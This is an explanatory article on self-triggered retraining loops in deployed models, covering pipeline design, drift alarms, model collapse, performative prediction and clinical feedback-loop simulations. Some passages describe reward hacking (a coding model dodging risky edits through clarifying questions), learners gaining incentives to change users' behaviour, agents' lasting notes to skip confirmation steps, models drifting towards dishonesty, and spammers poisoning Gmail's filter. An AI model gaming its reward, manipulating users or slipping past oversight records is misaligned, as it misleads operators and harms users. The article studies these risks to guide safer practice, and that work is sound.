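# Risks of self-triggered retraining loops in deployed AI systems

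## What a self-triggered retraining loop is

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. In the simplest arrangement, engineers train a model once, test it, release it and leave it unchanged. Many operators instead use a retraining loop, a cycle in which data from a deployed model's use trains the version that replaces it. The loop is self-triggered when a schedule, an alarm, newly arrived data or the AI system itself starts the cycle without a person deciding on that particular update.

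The practice is common. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 18 engineers who looked after models in fields from advertising to banking, and found that most technical steps ran automatically and that models were typically retrained regularly on fresh data. Using it on language models is newer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can ship an improved version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. Human review, version records and a way to undo updates matter more for a language model than for a spam filter, because a bad update can change how honestly the model answers and which requests it refuses, rather than just misplacing some mail.

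### One cycle, step by step

For example, a mail provider might retrain its spam filter every night on users' reports. During the day, the filter scores each incoming message and sends it to the inbox or the spam folder. The provider logs the message, the score and what the user did next. Users correct the filter with two buttons, "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen), an early account of Google's mail filtering, describes both buttons.

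Before logs can be used as training data, a person or a rule must turn them into labels, the answers that the next version should give. This step is easy to get wrong, because users report only mistakes and many never report anything. Suppose a new scam reaches 10,000 inboxes and 3,000 people report it. A rule that counts every unreported inbox message as legitimate produces 3,000 "spam" labels and 7,000 "legitimate" labels for the same text, and a filter that fits those labels will rate the scam 70% likely to be legitimate. Taylor and colleagues warned of this case and thought the problem was worse in the spam folder, where few people look for legitimate mail. In systems that learn by trial and error, the logs become rewards instead of labels. Rewards are numerical scores that the system is trained to increase.

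A retraining run starts when a condition called the trigger is met, such as a timer reaching midnight. Software then checks the data. *MLOps*, Google Cloud's guide to automated pipelines for predictive models, describes a design in which missing or unexpected fields stop the run so that people can investigate, while a large change in the data's statistics is a reason to retrain.

The old version keeps serving users while training produces a candidate. The candidate must then pass an approval check, which is a test or human decision, before it serves users. Google Cloud recommends comparing the candidate with the current model on test data, both overall and by segment, because average performance can improve while results get worse for customers in one region. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, adds a requirement that every candidate correctly classify a fixed set of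 known attacks and normal content before launch.

The last step is promotion, which puts the new version into service. Careful operators use a staged release, or canary, in which they first send the candidate a small share of traffic and compare it with the old version. If the candidate does worse, they can return the service to the old version, which is called a rollback. This only works if the old version still exists, so Google Cloud's list of records for each run includes a pointer to the previous model. By morning, the new filter is sorting the mail that will supply the next night's labels.

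### Why operators automate the cycle

Models tend to become less accurate as they age. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets from hospitals, airlines, finance and weather, each time on one year of data, and then measured the error on later data. Quality fell with age in 91% of the 128 pairings of model and dataset, although the team had picked datasets without abrupt changes. Some models held steady for years, while others ran well for a long time and then failed suddenly. These were small classical models, so the percentage does not apply to language models, but operators of language models also cannot tell from a model's age alone when it will need replacing.

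Retraining a model by hand is slow. Google Cloud notes that teams who carry out every step manually typically release a new version only a couple of times a year. But Taylor and colleagues observed that a phishing campaign against one bank's customers can change its content hourly. Each manual update also takes time that people could spend building something else.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, make the strongest claim for automation. They criticise "train-then-fix", in which operators freeze a model at release and retrain it only after it has visibly got worse. They see little excuse for ignoring a deployed system's measure of its own performance if the world is too complex for any finite training phase. Their examples are commercial. Cursor's code-completion model, which learns from accepted and rejected suggestions, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance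 rate. Lyft's ride-matching system, which updates itself from the outcomes of its matches, brought in more than $30 million of extra revenue a year. Both results come from the companies' own accounts of successful projects and concern outcomes that are easy to count. Even so, Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and ran extensive live experiments before the global release.

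### What starts a run, and what a person still decides

Google Cloud lists five ways to start a training run. A person can launch it, or it can start automatically on a schedule, when new training data arrives, when performance falls noticeably, or when the distribution of incoming data changes significantly. An AI agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, could also decide to start a run if it has access to the training system.

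Schedules are the crudest of these. In the interview study *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), retraining intervals ranged from hourly to every few months, and no participant reported a scientific procedure for setting them. One team started each retraining run as soon as the last one finished, because a run took three to four hours.

The usefulness of an alarm as a retraining trigger depends on what it measures. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between an input x and the correct output y, and it makes a deployed model less accurate. For example, emails containing "verify your account" once came mostly from banks and now come mostly from thieves. A change in P(x) alone, such as a seasonal flood of shop newsletters, may do no harm. Google Cloud's guide uses "concept drift" loosely for shifts in the inputs. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei et al.,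 2026) keeps the stricter meaning and separates drift from data corruption, in which an upstream fault garbles the inputs but their true relation to the outputs stays the same. Retraining corrects for drift, but after corruption it fits the model to garbled data. An alarm based on the error rate may not distinguish the two, and it also has to wait for labels, which can arrive long after the prediction.

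Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, shows how badly alarms can misfire. In a card-fraud dataset he considered for his experiments, 190 of 428 input features had shifted by the midpoint, yet the model's performance showed no consistent decline. An alarm on the error rate used up all its allotted retraining runs on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations. In the main experiments, where models stayed frozen between runs, retraining on a plain schedule beat both an error threshold and a statistical drift alarm when the change was abrupt or gradual. The alarms did better only when old patterns kept returning. Dasari used a simple linear classifier and a fixed number of retraining runs, so a team with other constraints might get a different ranking.

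A retraining trigger can itself be learned. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli V and Ji (2026) trained a small decision algorithm to choose, for each batch of flight-delay data, whether to update the model or wait. It triggered about 169 updates when rewarded for overall accuracy and about 8 when rewarded for the F1 score, which balances missed delays against false alarms. The underlying predictor barely beat chance, so the experiment is weak evidence about which reward is better for passengers. But it shows that the choice of reward can change the number of updates twentyfold without anyone deciding on individual updates.

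A loop can trigger retraining automatically without promoting the new model automatically. A person can label doubtful examples, stop a run over bad data, approve the candidate, widen the staged release or order a rollback. In SE-ML's practice guide *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production Monitoring and Training Pipelines*, the trigger is automatic and clear cases get automatic labels, but human annotators label ambiguous ones. Full Stack Deep Learning's *Lecture 6* describes a weekly loop in which someone is more likely to look over the results and spot-check predictions than to rely on a threshold alone. Sadeghian and colleagues add an intermediate response for when signs of drift appear but labels are too scarce for safe retraining. The system alerts an operator and keeps the current model in service. These interventions differ from writing the rules in advance, because a person who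 sets an accuracy threshold has not reviewed the models later tested against it.

### What an update changes

Full retraining trains a new model on a chosen period of data, such as the last month. A bad batch drops out of the training set once the window has moved past it, though its influence may survive in labels that the affected model helped to produce. Incremental updating continues from the current weights and adds only the new examples. It takes less time and compute, but each version keeps whatever the previous version learned, and undoing a mistake requires a copy saved before it happened. In the extreme case, the model changes after every example, and there is no distinct candidate for anyone to approve. Continuous updating is still attractive. In Dasari's tests, which combined it with immediate labels, no retraining policy beat never fully retraining by a practically significant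 margin.

Language models can be retrained through preference tuning, which trains a model to favour responses that people rated well. The ratings can be explicit, such as a thumbs-up, or inferred from behaviour. Cursor does something closely related by turning users' reactions to Composer into rewards. Training on any such score risks reward hacking, in which a model scores well through behaviour the designers did not want. Instead of ratings, the method in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses textual feedback such as error messages, trains the lessons into the model, and redeploys it to gather more experience.

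An agent can change without any training if it writes notes to a file after each task and reads them before the next one. Its behaviour can then shift from week to week while its weights stay fixed. Strictly speaking, this is not a retraining loop. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classes the closest established techniques, prompting and the retrieval of stored documents, as changes to a model's context. It treats how long a change lasts as a separate question from what changes. For oversight, how long a change lasts can matter more. A lasting note to skip a confirmation step affects every later task, and a version record that covers only the weights will show no update.

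### Where the four failures enter

A feedback loop, in the harmful sense, is a process in which a model's outputs alter the data on which it is later trained. (Engineers also use the phrase for the intended return of data to training.) The loop arises between serving and labelling. For example, when a spam filter puts a legitimate newsletter in the spam folder, few users correct the mistake. If the labelling rule counts uncorrected emails as correctly sorted, the next version of the filter learns from the mistaken label.

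Data poisoning means placing data in a training set to change what the model learns. Poisoned data can enter during logging and labelling, wherever outsiders can send messages or press feedback buttons. Bursztein reported at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018 in which spammers tried to skew Gmail's filter by marking large amounts of spam as "not spam". In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made another filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages.

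Silent behavioural drift is a change in a system's behaviour that its operator's checks do not detect. The cause may lie in the data, the reward or the training code, but the change goes unnoticed because the approval check measures something else. It differs from concept drift, in which the world changes rather than the system. For example, a mail filter could become more accurate overall while starting to lose mail in one minority language, and a check on average accuracy would still pass the new version.

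The audit trail consists of the records that link a version in service to its data, code, settings, test results and approver. It can break at any step, such as when a log expires, someone overwrites a set of labels, or a version is promoted without a record of who or what approved it. A nightly loop produces about 365 versions a year, so if a fault begins in January and engineers discover it in March, they may have to search sixty versions. SE-ML advises versioning every batch of new data and linking it to the training run that uses it. Google Cloud's list of records includes the pipeline version, the settings, the test scores and who or what executed the run, but not the approver.

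### Why honesty is harder to check than accuracy

An operator has a fairly clear way to test a spam filter's accuracy, which is to run the filter from before and after retraining on held-back labelled mail and count the errors. The labels may be imperfect, but users usually correct the filter's mistakes because they find them annoying.

User ratings don't reliably show whether a model is honest or refuses the right requests. A user who receives a confident falsehood may be pleased with it and rate it highly, so the logs record a success. A model can refuse too often or too rarely, but a thumbs-down on a refusal doesn't show whether the refusal was wrong, because users also press it when the model was right to refuse. If the operator tunes on these ratings and also uses them to judge the staged release, the check will repeat the ratings' errors instead of catching them.

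Tests can also miss an increase in rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 requests of some kind, and an update doubles the rate. A test of 1,000 such requests would find no failures about 90% of the time before the update and about 82% of the time after it, so an operator who ran the test both times would usually see no failures in either.

Some changes also look like good conduct in any single conversation. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise code that the model never wrote. Asking a question is often right, so the fault showed only in the overall rate of editing. Monitoring caught it, and the engineers changed the reward. They argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with than simulated tests do, since people with work to finish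 notice when a tool stops helping. That holds as long as the reward captures what users want and users can tell whether they got it. They often can with working code but often cannot with a flattering or subtly false answer, so an operator who wants to catch a shift towards such answers has to write separate tests before the loop next runs.

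## Mathematical models of feedback loops

Researchers can prove that a feedback loop converges, diverges or degrades its own data if certain assumptions hold, but real pipelines break several of them. Most of the theory also leaves out attackers, approval checks and rollback, and assumes that every new version is deployed immediately.

### A model that changes what it predicts

A bank that rates an applicant as risky will charge more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences its own outcome like this. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears while a model with parameters θ is in service. Retraining then follows the rule

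θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θₜ),

where ℓ is the loss, a score for how badly the model fits an example. Each version is the best fit to data that the previous version helped to produce. A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data gives back the same model.

Suppose a video service predicts how many minutes a day its users will watch cookery programmes, and shows more of them when the prediction is higher. Average viewing is a + eθ, where θ is the predicted number of minutes, a is what people would watch if the service predicted none, and e is the extra viewing that each predicted minute causes. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction is the average, so each retraining sets θ to the average viewing under the previous prediction. The table uses a = 10 and a first prediction of 10.

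| e | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 19.4 | settles at 20 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 | grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 6.9 | settles at 6.7 |

The resting point solves θ = a + eθ, so it equals a/(1 − e). Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from that point by e. If e is above 1, a change in the prediction changes viewing by a larger amount, so retraining diverges. A negative e describes a self-defeating forecast, such as a predicted traffic jam that drivers then avoid.

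The general theorem uses three constants. The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the model moves the data: the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. (The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which probability must travel to turn one into the other.) The curvature γ says how sharply the loss bends upwards around its minimum, and a loss with γ above zero is called strongly convex. The smoothness constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

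ε < γ/β,

and each round then shrinks the distance to it by a factor of εβ/γ or better. Sharp curvature holds the minimum in place when the data shift, while a large β lets a small shift move it a long way. In the cookery example ε is the size of e, and squared error has γ = β = 2, so the condition says that e must lie between −1 and 1.

If any one assumption fails, Perdomo and colleagues can construct a case in which retraining never settles. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still lists all three as necessary for the guarantee. In the simplest failure, the outcome is 0 when θ is at least ½ and 1 when θ is lower. Retraining then moves θ back and forth between 0 and 1 forever, much as spammers might drop a trick while the filter blocks it and return to it once the retrained filter no longer does.

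When the condition isn't met, retraining may or may not settle. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender that retrained a credit-scoring model on 18,357 records while applicants adjusted three of their ten features, such as their number of credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds at low sensitivity but failed to settle at high sensitivity. A version that took one small training step per round also settled at low sensitivity, although none of the sensitivities tested met its theoretical condition.

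A loop that settles can still be a problem for the operator. At 20 minutes, the cookery prediction is exactly right and would pass an accuracy check, yet people now watch twice as much as they would if the service predicted none. Restoring the first model doesn't help much if the loop keeps running, because the next retraining will produce a prediction of 15 minutes.

A stable model can also perform badly on the loss it is trained to minimize. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when ε is small and the loss is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that for any ε between γ/2β and γ/β, there are problems in which retraining converges to the worst available model.

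Later theory addresses harder cases. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that decisions based on a threshold can leave no stable point. Where stable points do exist but the feedback is too strong for the convergence theorem, finding one is PPAD-hard, so nobody expects a fast general method. The paper also cites a more hopeful result by Farina and Perdomo, that if an operator updates with a no-regret algorithm (one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight), the collection of all versions becomes stable on average, however the data respond. That guarantee requires the operator to keep every version and serve one drawn at random, whereas a normal pipeline serves the newest.

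### Records that exist only where the system acted

Retraining in performative prediction draws on all the data that the model produces, but many systems record outcomes only for the cases they selected. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies an example with one police officer and two regions. An urn holds balls of two colours, one colour for each region. Every day the software draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching region. If the officer finds a crime there, the software adds another ball of that colour.

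If both regions have the same crime rate, the long-run share of balls for region A is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split between 0% and 100% is equally likely, and collecting more data will not show that the regions are alike. If crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the share for B is certain to approach 100%, although B has only about 52% of the crime.

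Residents' reports help because they come in regardless of where the officer is. If reports and the officer's discoveries carry equal weight and both follow the true crime rates, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives region B 53.6% of patrols in the same example, compared with the correct share of 52.4%. Data that the model doesn't control therefore removes most of the error here, but the error grows as the crime rates move apart or as discoveries gain weight.

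The proposed correction discards records in proportion to patrols. If the officer visits A on 90% of days, the software drops 90% of the incidents discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. If p is the chance of a patrol in A, and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates, then the chance of adding a ball for A is p × λ_A × (1 − p), and for B it is (1 − p) × λ_B × p. The patrol terms cancel, so new balls arrive in the ratio of the crime rates. Weighting each incident by one divided by the patrol probability has the same effect and wastes less data.

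Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on an implementation of PredPol, a commercial policing system, using data from Oakland. They ran 300 simulated years in which the software retrained on the previous 180 days of incidents. Without the correction, the share of patrols sent to the busiest region varied widely from run to run. With it, the share was still noisy but hovered around the right value. They assumed in the simulation that discovered and reported crimes follow the true rates. However, they cite considerable evidence that reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and say that the correction might fail in that case.

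The correction also needs a known, non-zero chance of looking in each place. No weighting can recover evidence about messages that a spam filter always hides, so the operator would have to deliver a few of them on purpose, which is tolerable for newsletters. The same problem arises when a language model refuses every request of some dangerous kind, but answering a random sample of those requests could do harm, so people have to review a sample of the refusals instead.

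### Training on a model's own outputs

Generative models can produce entire training examples, including text and images. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) use the term "model collapse" for the decline that occurs when each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output. In early collapse, the model loses rare content. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety. They attribute the decline to limited sample sizes, models that cannot represent the true distribution, and flaws in the training procedure.

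A finite sample size alone is enough to shrink the variance of a model repeatedly fitted to its own output. Suppose a system draws n numbers and fits a normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. It then discards the numbers, draws n new ones from the fitted distribution, and repeats. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The sample is closer to that mean than to the mean of the distribution it was drawn from, so each fit keeps, on average, only (n − 1)/n of the variance. After k rounds, the expected variance is ((n − 1)/n)ᵏ of the original. With n = 100 and 100 rounds, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

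Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but every run still collapses. Shumailov and colleagues prove their theorem for this unbiased version, and Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculate how fast the collapse happens. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, but a 20% fall followed by a 20% rise leaves only 96% of the original variance. The variance therefore shrinks in a typical run, while a few runs with high variance keep the average constant. For the same reason, the 37% figure for the maximum-likelihood version overstates how much variance a typical run keeps. The median run keeps only about 13% after 100 rounds.

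The number of rounds until collapse grows roughly in proportion to n, the number of examples per round, which Suresh and colleagues take as a sign that forgetting could be very slow in practice. With a million examples per round, the expected variance after 100 rounds is still 99.99% of the original. Rare content is lost much sooner, because its survival depends on how often that particular item occurs. A phrase that appears once in a million-word sample has a more than one in three chance of being absent from the next sample, and once it is gone it can't return. Suresh and colleagues found that the time to forget a word is about proportional to its count in the original text. Safety behaviour may therefore be vulnerable, since the conversations in which a refusal is vital may be a tiny part of the traffic.

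Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, training each generation on text generated by the previous one. Later generations predicted real text less well. They produced more of the sentences that the first model was likely to produce, along with some errors it would never have made. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor.

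### Whether keeping the original data prevents collapse

That last result suggests a remedy, and Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that earlier work had assumed the wrong kind of loop. Data usually pile up instead of replacing what came before. They analysed linear regression, in which each model labels the next model's training examples with some random noise. Let E be the first model's error. If new data replace old, the error after n rounds is nE. If every round's data stay in the training set alongside the originals, it is

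E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds E × π²/6, or about 1.64E. After 100 rounds, replacement has multiplied the error by 100 and accumulation by 1.63. The reason is that round i makes up only 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise moves the fit by 1/i and adds 1/i² to the squared error. Having more data isn't enough by itself. If the training set grows at the same pace but consists entirely of the latest model's output, the error still rises without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of n.

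Their experiments mostly agreed. Small language models trained on children's stories got worse under replacement but not under accumulation. The exception was a model that generated faces, whose error kept rising slowly even when all the data was kept. Its faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear, which suggests that average error can stay low while uncommon features vanish.

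Other theorists reach more pessimistic conclusions, partly because they measure something different. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving. These results concern whether a model keeps improving as its dataset grows, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues rule out only unlimited worsening over repeated rounds, so both can hold for the same system. An operator who wants each update to beat the last should worry about the more pessimistic results, while one who mainly wants to avoid a slow decline can take some comfort from Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding.

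Work from 2026 has narrowed the conditions further:

- *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) confirms that error stays bounded when data accumulate, but finds no extra benefit from accumulation if each round's sample is larger than the last. Since storage costs rise as well, it leans towards ordinary retraining in that case.
- *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators that receive fresh real data in every round. One source of error, which comes from cutting the ideal generating process short, is enough to make them drift away from the real data.
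- *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers several models that train on each other's outputs. A model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if its suppliers are themselves anchored to stable sources, and it collapses if any chain of suppliers leads back to an unanchored one. A company that labels its logs with another company's model would need to know how that model gets its data.

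*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) contains the result most relevant to user ratings, because it models selection. It starts from a theorem by Kazdan and colleagues. If a normal distribution is refitted each round to all the data so far, with 100 new samples per round, it keeps about 98% of its variance in expectation, however many rounds are run. Qiao and colleagues add a filter that keeps only the outputs closest to a preferred target. The average then moves to the target and the variance falls to zero, even though the process never deletes accumulated data. In a one-dimensional version with large samples, where each round keeps the half of the outputs nearest the current average, about 2% of the variance remains after 100 rounds.

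Qiao and colleagues were mainly concerned with hospitals and banks that check synthetic data against a narrow set of local records, but the same mathematics covers choosing the best of several outputs and other ways of training towards a preference. Tuning a model on users' ratings selects outputs in a similar way. If most users like confident, agreeable answers, keeping the old logs may not preserve other kinds of answer, because the favoured ones make up a larger share of the data each round. A filter that compares outputs with a broad sample of real data can prevent the collapse. Qiao and colleagues doubt that an organisation short of data will have such a sample, though a company with a large archive of human-written text might.

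### Rewards that span several updates

The cookery loop raises viewing without any reward for doing so, because each version fits the previous day's data. A learner can also score better by changing its users, but training may not find that strategy. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, ordinary retraining settles on a forecast of 75% heads, which is exactly right and has an expected squared error of 0.188. A forecast of 83% pushes the coin to 77% heads. That forecast is wrong, but the error falls to 0.183 because the coin has become more predictable. Ordinary retraining never finds the 83% forecast, because every round treats the data as fixed.

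Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, examined what would make a learner raise its score by changing the data it receives. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can do better by improving its predictions or by making its audience easier to predict, for instance by driving away readers with unusual tastes. The paper defines an incentive as present if the behaviour would raise the score, and as hidden if the learning algorithm wouldn't train the learner to act on it. Training only on immediate results usually hides the incentive to change users, but adding an outer loop that compares learners over several updates can lead them to act on it.

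Population-based training, the main outer loop tested, runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. In one test, a learner played a game against its own previous move. Defecting always raised the immediate reward by half a point but lowered the next turn's reward by a full point. Learners trained only on immediate reward were supposed to defect, and ordinary ones did. With the outer loop and a large population, they often cooperated, giving up present reward for future reward. Another standard algorithm, Q-learning, did the same in three of five runs without an outer loop, because its own pattern of play made cooperation appear to earn more. Designers therefore can't assume that a system trained only on immediate reward will act only for immediate reward.

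In a news service simulated by Krueger and colleagues, the outer loop made recommenders accurate sooner and also changed the audience faster. At the same level of accuracy, it caused larger changes in users, but only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. The researchers designed the simulation so that recommendations altered readers' interests, so its results don't show how easily real readers change. To prevent these effects, they proposed rotating learners among separate copies of the environment so that none would benefit from its own influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

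A retraining pipeline can contain an outer loop without anyone intending it. An operator who keeps whichever version had the best engagement over the past month is selecting across updates, as is software that tunes training settings on results gathered after release. An approval check based on those results would reward versions that changed users in ways that improved the results. The toy simulations can't show how often this happens with language models, which would require training experiments on user approval. But they give a reason to have people review how a candidate got its score before it is promoted.

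### Where deployed systems depart from the theory

Modern neural networks violate the convexity assumption because their loss has many local minima instead of one. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of the problem by treating the data as dependent on a model's predictions instead of its weights. This is closer to practice because users respond to a model's answers, and two networks with different weights can give the same answers.

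Perdomo and colleagues also assume that releasing the same model twice produces the same data. Real users remember, and their tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the service. An operator who sees cookery viewing rise from 10 to 15 to 17.5 minutes can't tell from those figures whether the service caused the rise. An automatic alarm can't distinguish the causes either, so it may trigger retraining, and the new version will cause the next shift. To estimate e, the operator needs to keep a comparison group on an older version long enough for the difference to show. A staged release that lasts a few hours is probably too short.

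The collapse theorems overstate the risk for some pipelines and understate it for others. A spam filter doesn't write the mail it learns from, so it influences the next version mainly through the labels. A coding model learns partly from what programmers do with its suggestions, which adds outside information every round. The reassuring results depend on keeping the original data, and a pipeline that retrains on the last month of logs discards it. If those logs consist largely of the model's own outputs, the operator is in the replacement case, where each round's outputs replace the earlier data, and nightly retraining quickly produces many rounds. Keeping a fixed archive from before the loop began and mixing it into every run is an inexpensive precaution.

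The equations also don't account for operators stepping in. Someone would probably notice if predicted viewing climbed past an hour a day. A loop that settles on a bad model is harder to catch, because the model's predictions are accurate and its versions have stopped changing. The theorems cover error and variance, so an operator who wants to know whether a settled model has become more flattering, or refuses the wrong requests, has to compare its answers with those of a version saved before the loop started.

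## Simulations and training experiments without an attacker

Simulations can include details that the theorems leave out, such as real patient records and doctors who ignore some of a model's warnings. Researchers can also use them to compare recorded outcomes with what would have happened without the model, which no hospital can observe. In training experiments, researchers update an actual model on data that its own behaviour helped to produce. With no attacker involved, models in these studies have lost accuracy, lied to users and stopped refusing dangerous requests.

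### Correct warnings that look like false alarms

Suppose a model warns that a patient is likely to die, staff respond in time and the patient lives. The hospital's records now show a patient who had the signs of dying but survived, so the correct warning looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on many such records will underestimate the risk. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this process in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems.

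In their retraining experiment, they split intensive-care records into ten periods of equal length. They trained a model to predict deaths in one period, then simulated its use in the next by changing some of the recorded deaths to survivals. The share of correct warnings that prevented a death ranged from 5% to 75%. They then retrained the model with the altered records, reset the warning threshold so that the model would still catch 90% of deaths, and moved on to the next period.

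Even at the 5% setting, specificity, the share of survivors who correctly receive no warning, was 0.27 after one retraining, compared with 0.44 when the warnings had no effect on the records. The AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient who dies above a random survivor, fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The losses levelled off after two or three retrainings. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a 9% to 39% loss of specificity after one retraining in the published version of the study.

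A model that underrates danger probably raises more false alarms here because its threshold is set to catch 90% of deaths. As the scores of dying patients fall towards those of survivors, the threshold has to drop to meet that target, and more survivors score above it. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model rightly rated as safe died because staff neglected them. A few deaths among patients with very low scores can lower the threshold a lot, so the specificity figures probably don't measure the effect of prevented deaths alone.

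Vaid and colleagues tried adding a field that showed whether staff had acted on a prediction, and tried dropping patients whose predictions staff had acted on from the training data. Either step mostly restored a combined measure of how many deaths the model finds and how many of its warnings are right, but specificity stayed low. Both steps require the hospital to record which warnings staff acted on, and the researchers criticise the common practice of deploying models without such tracking. According to ACP Internist, they also want developers to simulate the planned updates separately for each hospital before using a model there.

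One model can also spoil another's training data. In another experiment, Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that warned of kidney injury and then trained a new model to predict deaths. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of those deaths became survivals, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. Engineers who traced only the new model's own versions would miss the cause, which lies in a different product.

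*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson et al., 2021) describes the general problem in causal terms. A risk score that prompts treatment affects the outcome it predicts, so a new score fitted to the resulting data is miscalibrated once it replaces the old one. For example, suppose patients with certain symptoms have a 40% risk of dying without treatment, and treatment halves it. A model retrained on data from treated patients estimates their risk at 20%. If staff treat only patients above 30%, they stop treating this group, and its risk returns to 40%.

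### Wrong warnings that come true

A model that wrongly rates a patient as beyond help can also cause that patient's death, because doctors who trust it may switch from treatment to palliative care. The death then makes the prediction look right. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this error with 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated doctor trusted it, the simulation changed the recorded survival to a death.

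The corrupted death labels soon outnumber the genuine ones. Of 1,000 patients, about 100 would die in any case and 900 would live. A model that wrongly flags 20% of the survivors, the study's starting rate, flags 180 of them. If doctors always follow the model, the next training set contains 280 deaths, 180 of which the model caused.

With full trust, the false positive rate (the share of true survivors whom the model flags) kept rising with further updates. In a test with about 50 updates, the AUC barely changed. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if every patient's score rises together, many more cross the threshold while the order stays the same. An approval check based on AUC would have approved these versions.

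Adam and colleagues also ran the records in date order and compared yearly updates with a model frozen on the earliest data. Updating worked much better when predictions had no effect on outcomes, but the frozen model did better when predictions affected them. Earlier researchers had recommended retraining on only the past year's data, because that adapted fastest after the hospital changed its records system in 2008. With the feedback loop present, this was one of the worst policies, and keeping all the data from before and after the model's release was among the best. An operator who sees accuracy fall therefore needs to know whether the world has changed or the model's predictions have changed the labels it trains on, because the remedies conflict.

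The researchers also simulated doctors whose trust in the model fell as its error rate rose. This slowed the damage with one kind of model but failed with a random forest. The random forest's error rate on the old training data fell even while the loop continued, so the doctors trusted it more. Human review can fail in the same way if reviewers monitor the wrong metric.

In a follow-up, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, assumed that every false prediction of death came true, which they call a worst case. They looked for choices that engineers could control:

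- Setting the threshold to maximise the F1 score produced a false positive rate of 19% on the hospital data. A threshold with a rate of 9% gave up a little accuracy at the start and did better in the long run.
- When the initial false positive rate was 20%, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than a simple linear classifier, because it could fit the false labels more closely. At 10% there was no clear difference.
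- Frequent updates did no more harm than rare ones if the operator kept all the data. With a sliding window that discarded old records, frequent updates were worse. This agrees with the theoretical contrast between accumulating data and replacing it.

They also compared a person who corrects half of the model's errors at random with a threshold that halves the number of errors. The model deteriorated less with the person's corrections. This is a reason for reviewers to spend some of their time checking labels, although doctors who have seen a prediction may not judge it independently. Adam and colleagues suggest recording a doctor's opinion before and after the prediction for a random sample of patients.

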